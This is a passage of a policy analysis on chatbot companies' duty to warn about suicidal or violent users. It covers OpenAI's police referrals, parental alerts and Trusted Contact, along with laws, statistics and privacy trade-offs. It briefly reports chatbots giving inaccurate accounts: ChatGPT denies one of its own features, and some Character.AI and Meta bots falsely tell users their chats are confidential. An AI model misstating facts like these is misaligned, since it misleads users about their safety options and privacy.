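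Altman then met Solomon and British Columbia's premier, David Eby. He offered to report threats directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), review previously flagged accounts, set up protocols for redirecting users in distress, give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office, and help with the province's recommendations on regulation (The Tyee, 2026). Solomon took the review to mean that OpenAI would apply its new standard to old cases and report any that met it. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed stronger referral criteria but did not specifically confirm that they would apply retroactively, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. This gap matters because someone whom reviewers banned but did not report under the old standard could still be dangerous.

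Under the more flexible criteria described in the April policy, the risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user need not have discussed a target, a means or a time. On paper, OpenAI's threshold is therefore broader in one respect than California's duty for therapists, which requires an identifiable victim. The company's wording has also become firmer, from saying in 2025 that it "may" refer such cases to saying in 2026 that it notifies the police.

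OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With over a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one referral for every five million users. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether the new criteria made referrals more common. It also did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including those details.

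OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That means he was arrested in June, so he cannot be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions.

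### Do the parental alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the alerts in 2026. Its testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent's. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts and no alert came. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a test in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and no alert came. Other tests lasted up to an hour, with the same result.

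In the tests, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That would make some sense, since it would avoid alarming parents over a single remark, but it would miss a teenager who opens a new account in the middle of a crisis. However, the testers could not inspect OpenAI's system, and human reviewers may have had other reasons for not sending an alert.

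Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the overall count and says that OpenAI disputed the findings. The count is not a failure rate, because many of the prompts may not have called for an alert. The results from the new accounts are stronger evidence, because the testers using them spoke openly about suicide and self-harm.

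Many teenagers are outside this system. A parent who has not linked accounts gets no alert, and a teenager who signs up as an adult is moved to the teen version only if OpenAI's age-prediction software detects that the user is a minor. In the institute's tests over many days, the software never moved such an account, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

### Trusted Contact

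For adults, OpenAI offers Trusted Contact, announced on 7 May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult in the settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature stays off unless they accept within a week. According to OpenAI's help page, the feature is available only on personal accounts, so it does not cover people who use ChatGPT through an employer's or university's workspace.

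If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained reviewers then assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to have the conversation. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

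Telling the user first is probably wise, because therapists' warnings went much better when they discussed them with the patient beforehand. But a user who does not want help could then remove the contact, which the settings allow at any time. An hour is a long wait when someone is in immediate danger, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system. It also tells contacts that they are "not expected to act as a counselor". A worried friend could therefore receive a vague message and have to work out alone how urgent it is.

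The feature can only help people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked how users learn that it exists. She had used ChatGPT for some time and had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened her first account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When Lim asked about it by voice, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it.

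OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact does not yet work in voice mode, which may partly explain that answer. In a typed conversation, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company also said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a fairly popular feature could miss most of them.

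Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's log, tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she had run, people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts had asked for a similar way to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, saw some value in the feature but doubted that it would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot's suggestion may not overcome that belief.

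Rottenberg, who had confided in no one but ChatGPT, fits Lockman's description. If ChatGPT had suggested adding a contact in November 2024, she would probably have declined. The feature might have worked if she had set it up earlier, when she was using ChatGPT for cover letters and recipes, and left it on. Her parents or best friend could then have heard in November that something was wrong. For that to happen, OpenAI would have to offer the feature to people who are well, as Wilcox recommends. NPR's new user did not see such an offer.

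### Other companies

The other large chatbot companies had announced less by early 2026. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults. It wrote in December 2025 that when a classifier detects possible suicide risk, a banner directs the user to helplines and other human support. The banner doesn't notify anyone else. Google notifies parents when a child under 13 first uses Gemini through a supervised account, but the notification covers only that first use.

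In March 2025, Character.AI began sending parents weekly emails that listed how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what the teenager had written. That November it barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which removed much of the need for alerts to parents among users who give their real age. Meta came closest to OpenAI's approach when it announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm. It said it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI.

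### What the laws require

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots that focus on getting help to the user. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

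New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law requires a company to tell a parent, a friend or the police about a particular user. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number of the 988 crisis line before either law existed, so the referral rules would have added little in her case. California's SB 243 leaves companies' other legal obligations in place, so a court there could still impose a duty to warn.

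Canada may go further. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run chatbots. paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work* (2026) reports that it would also put in place crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Including violence matters because a person planning an attack is unlikely to call a helpline, so a protocol that only offered one would do little for the potential victims. But a "crisis intervention protocol" could mean anything from a message on the user's screen to a call to the RCMP. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on how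 the details are worked out. The bill appears to have still been awaiting passage in early December 2026, which leaves OpenAI's promises to Canada voluntary.

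## What warnings would achieve, and what they would cost

A duty to warn about suicide would apply to a very large number of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder calculated that this meant 1.2 million people. OpenAI said its estimate might change materially as its methods improved, and according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, its user counts can include the same person twice. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which would mean 1.8 million people a week if the share has not changed.

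### How many flags would be right

When a danger is rare, even fairly accurate software can flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

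Human review could improve these odds considerably. The last row of the table shows the result if reviewers dismissed 95% of the false positives and, by mistake, 10% of the correct flags.

| Hypothetical week | Users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent | Everyone else | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.2 million | 798.8 million | |
| Flagged by software | 1.08 million | 8 million | 12% |
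| Still flagged after review | 0.97 million | 0.4 million | 71% |

Review on this scale would be expensive. At five minutes per flag, it would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A company could set its software to flag fewer users, but the software would then miss more who are in danger. Even a perfect detector would flag 1.2 million people a week, all needing some response. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so a rule that sent the police to every suicidal user would be unworkable.

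Most of these people will not die by suicide. In a 2025 interview, Altman guessed that 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that perhaps 10% of them use ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). On that basis, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then died, or one for every 800 of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs in a given week. But both the 10% and the assumption that all of those users discussed suicide with ChatGPT are guesses. The ratio also depends on the period. If the same 1.2 million people came back every week for a year, 1,500 deaths a week would amount to about one in 15 of them.

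Neither the 12% nor the one in 800 is enough to decide whether warnings are worthwhile. Preventing an attempt matters even if the person would have survived it, and someone planning suicide may badly need help whether or not they would have acted. The harm from a mistaken alert also depends on who responds, since an unnecessary text from a friend is a minor embarrassment but an unnecessary visit from armed police can be dangerous.

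### Predicting suicide and detecting it

Clinicians are also poor at predicting which patients will die by suicide. A 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies that followed people over time. It found that prediction had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor did only marginally better than chance, according to the review *Suicide risk assessment*. *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* reports that the accuracy scores for suicide attempts ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

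No therapist would rely on one risk factor, so the meta-analysis is weaker evidence about clinical judgement than it first appears. But statistical models that combine several factors also predict suicide poorly. For most of the models in one systematic review, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide, according to *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. People also often move from thinking about suicide to acting within days or hours, according to the same article, so even a correct warning could easily arrive too late.

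What people say about suicide predicts it less well than one might expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes two 2011 meta-analyses, one of psychiatric in-patients and one of recently discharged patients. In both, the odds of suicide among patients with suicidal thoughts were less than three times those of other patients. However, all of these patients were already at high risk, and some presumably hid their thoughts. About half of the people who die by suicide deny any intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks, according to Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. People sometimes tell a chatbot what they don't tell a doctor, as Sophie Rottenberg did. Chat logs might therefore predict suicide better than clinical interviews, but studies of patients can't show whether they do.

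But a chatbot usually doesn't know the person's history. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to records of these.

A duty to warn could apply whenever a user states a plan, and recognising a stated plan is much easier than predicting a death. The best-known tests of chatbots provide little evidence of how well companies would do this, because the tests measure replies, and a chatbot can reply well without its company flagging the account. In a RAND study from August 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). OpenAI reported that GPT-5's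 replies met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for an earlier version. The evidence on detection is mixed. Techdirt cites a UCLA study in which language models noticed forms of distress that existing methods often miss, while Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which chatbots underestimated suicide risk.

### What mandatory duties did to homicide

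The most direct evidence on therapists' duty to warn suggests that it may have led to more deaths. Edwards, an economist, estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that a mandatory duty to warn raised a state's homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. He used the fact that states adopted different rules at different times. An earlier version of the analysis, in his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), compares each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed. It uses death certificates from 1981 to 2003 and adjusts for national trends and for factors such as unemployment, police spending and cocaine arrests.

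Several checks support the result. The increase was larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers. This is what one would expect if the laws caused it, because a patient who threatens an identifiable person usually knows them. The laws had almost no measurable effect on manslaughter, robbery or theft, so a general rise in crime probably doesn't explain the increase. Permissive laws had no statistically significant effect on homicide. That fits the case for permissive disclosure, although the estimate was too imprecise to show that those laws were harmless.

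There are good reasons to be cautious about Edwards's finding. He suggests that patients hid violent thoughts, or that therapists avoided asking about them and turned risky patients away, but he did not test either explanation. Many states also adopted their laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicide in some cities, and he could measure crack use only indirectly. The effect is surprisingly large, too. He cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, the laws would have had to make this group commit half again as many killings. Edwards replies that the relevant group is bigger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment.

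*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no effect among adults. This is harder to explain, since the laws concern threats to other people and cover patients of all ages. If the finding is right, a rule about violence could also make suicidal teenagers less safe.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. Patients who stop confiding in a therapist can lose treatment that might have prevented violence, but it is less clear what users lose when they stop confiding in ChatGPT, since the conversations could have been doing a great deal of good or none. In both cases, though, there is less information on which to base a warning.

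### Silence and the police

Therapists think a duty to warn makes patients less open. Edwards cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and a 1993 survey in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. But he points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. The surveys also relied on therapists' impressions, and therapists cannot easily know how much patients left unsaid.

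Suicidal people may most fear what happens after they tell someone. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many keep quiet to avoid involuntary hospitalisation, and that some avoid helplines for the same reason. Crisis lines sometimes call the police when they judge that a caller is in imminent danger, a practice known as "active rescue". People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that these interventions can be fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. This testimony cannot show how often a police visit saves someone, injures them or puts them off seeking help again, but it is a strong reason to treat the police as a last resort.

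The primer also describes a gentler method, the "warm handoff", in which someone already helping a person connects them directly with someone who can do more. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral. An email telling a parent that something is wrong is closer to the electronic referral, unless a trained person follows up.

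Canadian law professor Robert Diab makes a similar point about threats to others in *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (2026). He argues that police already knew more about the Tumbler Ridge shooter than OpenAI did. Officers had gone to her home for several mental health calls and had seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. OpenAI knew only what she had typed. A report might still have told the police something new, since they had no access to her chats, but it would have helped only if they had acted on it.

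### Privacy, liability and the temptation to stop looking

The most fundamental objection to a duty to warn is that it requires surveillance. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist compares a conversation with a chatbot to an email, a text message or a search query. Canada's earlier online harms bill, which never passed, exempted private messages and generally did not make platforms search for harmful content. Geist argues that covering chatbots would remove those protections and encourage companies to report too much. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

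For OpenAI, which already scans conversations, a duty to warn would change only what it does with the results, but the duty would also force companies to scan that would rather not. A better reply to the objection is that with a chatbot, unlike an email service, the company's own product is answering the user. It seems odd for a company to let its software discuss a suicide plan with someone for weeks and then say the conversation is not its concern.

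Companies could also be more honest with users about confidentiality. The psychiatry editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that therapists explain at the outset when they will break confidentiality. Some chatbots from Character.AI and Meta have wrongly told users that their chats were confidential. A clear notice would give people a fair choice, but it would also encourage them to hold back. Diab expects people to change what they say or stop talking if they believe anything they say could trigger a police report. Some could switch to models that run on their own computers, where no company would see a threat.

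Techdirt is more worried about how chatbots will reply. It predicts that California's law on companion chatbots will lead companies to push the 988 crisis line at any hint of distress or end the conversation. Law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, whose essay Techdirt quotes, argue that such responses can deepen shame and hopelessness. They also point to benefits that could be lost if companies act defensively. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but they are a reason not to shut these conversations down.

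Miers and Yeh want to protect companies from some liability for mental health support, so that companies can improve it without fearing a lawsuit over every attempt. Broad protection could also cover a company whose chatbot encouraged a suicide, so a narrower law could protect only good-faith decisions about whether to warn someone. It would have to include careful decisions not to warn, because otherwise the safest course for a company would be to report everybody. California's statute already gives therapists partial protection of this kind.

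A duty to act only on known dangers also gives companies a reason to avoid learning of them, and Lior warns in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that they might cut back their monitoring as a result. A legislature could prevent this by requiring them to monitor, as New York already does for suicidal talk on companion chatbots. Courts could instead hold companies responsible for dangers they should have noticed, as the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling did for therapists. Either solution strengthens Geist's objection by making monitoring a legal requirement rather than a company's choice, so no version of the duty can fully satisfy both Lior's concern and Geist's.

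### Narrower duties

Lior proposes that the duty should apply only after an automated system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. This would exclude most false positives and tie liability to what an employee knew. But a company could escape the duty by reviewing fewer cases, so a workable version would need to say which flags a company must review and how quickly. Reviewers will also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies to sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a user's risk is a different task, but there is little reason to think it is easier.

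Letting users choose a contact in advance avoids much of the privacy problem, because they consent while they are well and choose who will be told. Mistaken alerts also do relatively little harm. But OpenAI's Trusted Contact is voluntary for both the user and the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to let people add trusted contacts and hoped to launch as many of its planned improvements as possible that year. OpenAI launched the feature in May 2026. A law could require companies to offer every adult such a feature at sign-up, without requiring anyone to use it.

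The case for involving others without consent is strongest for minors. Parents are already responsible for their children's care, and a company can alert them without calling the police. But a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old have different claims to privacy, and Saltz and Leibowicz list the balance between teenagers' privacy and parents' rights as an open question. A rule should let reviewers contact someone else when the conversation suggests that a parent is abusive or is causing the danger. Edwards's finding on teenage suicide is uncertain, but it is a reason to test such alerts before making them mandatory.

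For threats to other people, some Canadian commentators have proposed an independent body between companies and the police. Diab compares it to the agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions from Canadian banks and decides which to pass on. Trained threat assessors could dismiss weak reports before they reached the police, and the public could hold such a body to account more easily than a company's safety team. Diab objects that it would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and see only fragments of a person's life. Access to police or health records could fill some of the gaps, but combining those records with private chats would make the system far more intrusive.

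Diab would prefer governments to develop voluntary standards with companies, the police and health professionals. Companies would then not have to predict crimes under threat of liability, and the standards could change as evidence came in. But a company could ignore the standards when they became costly. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether it had followed them unless it published how many users it flagged, how many cases people reviewed and what happened after each kind of alert.
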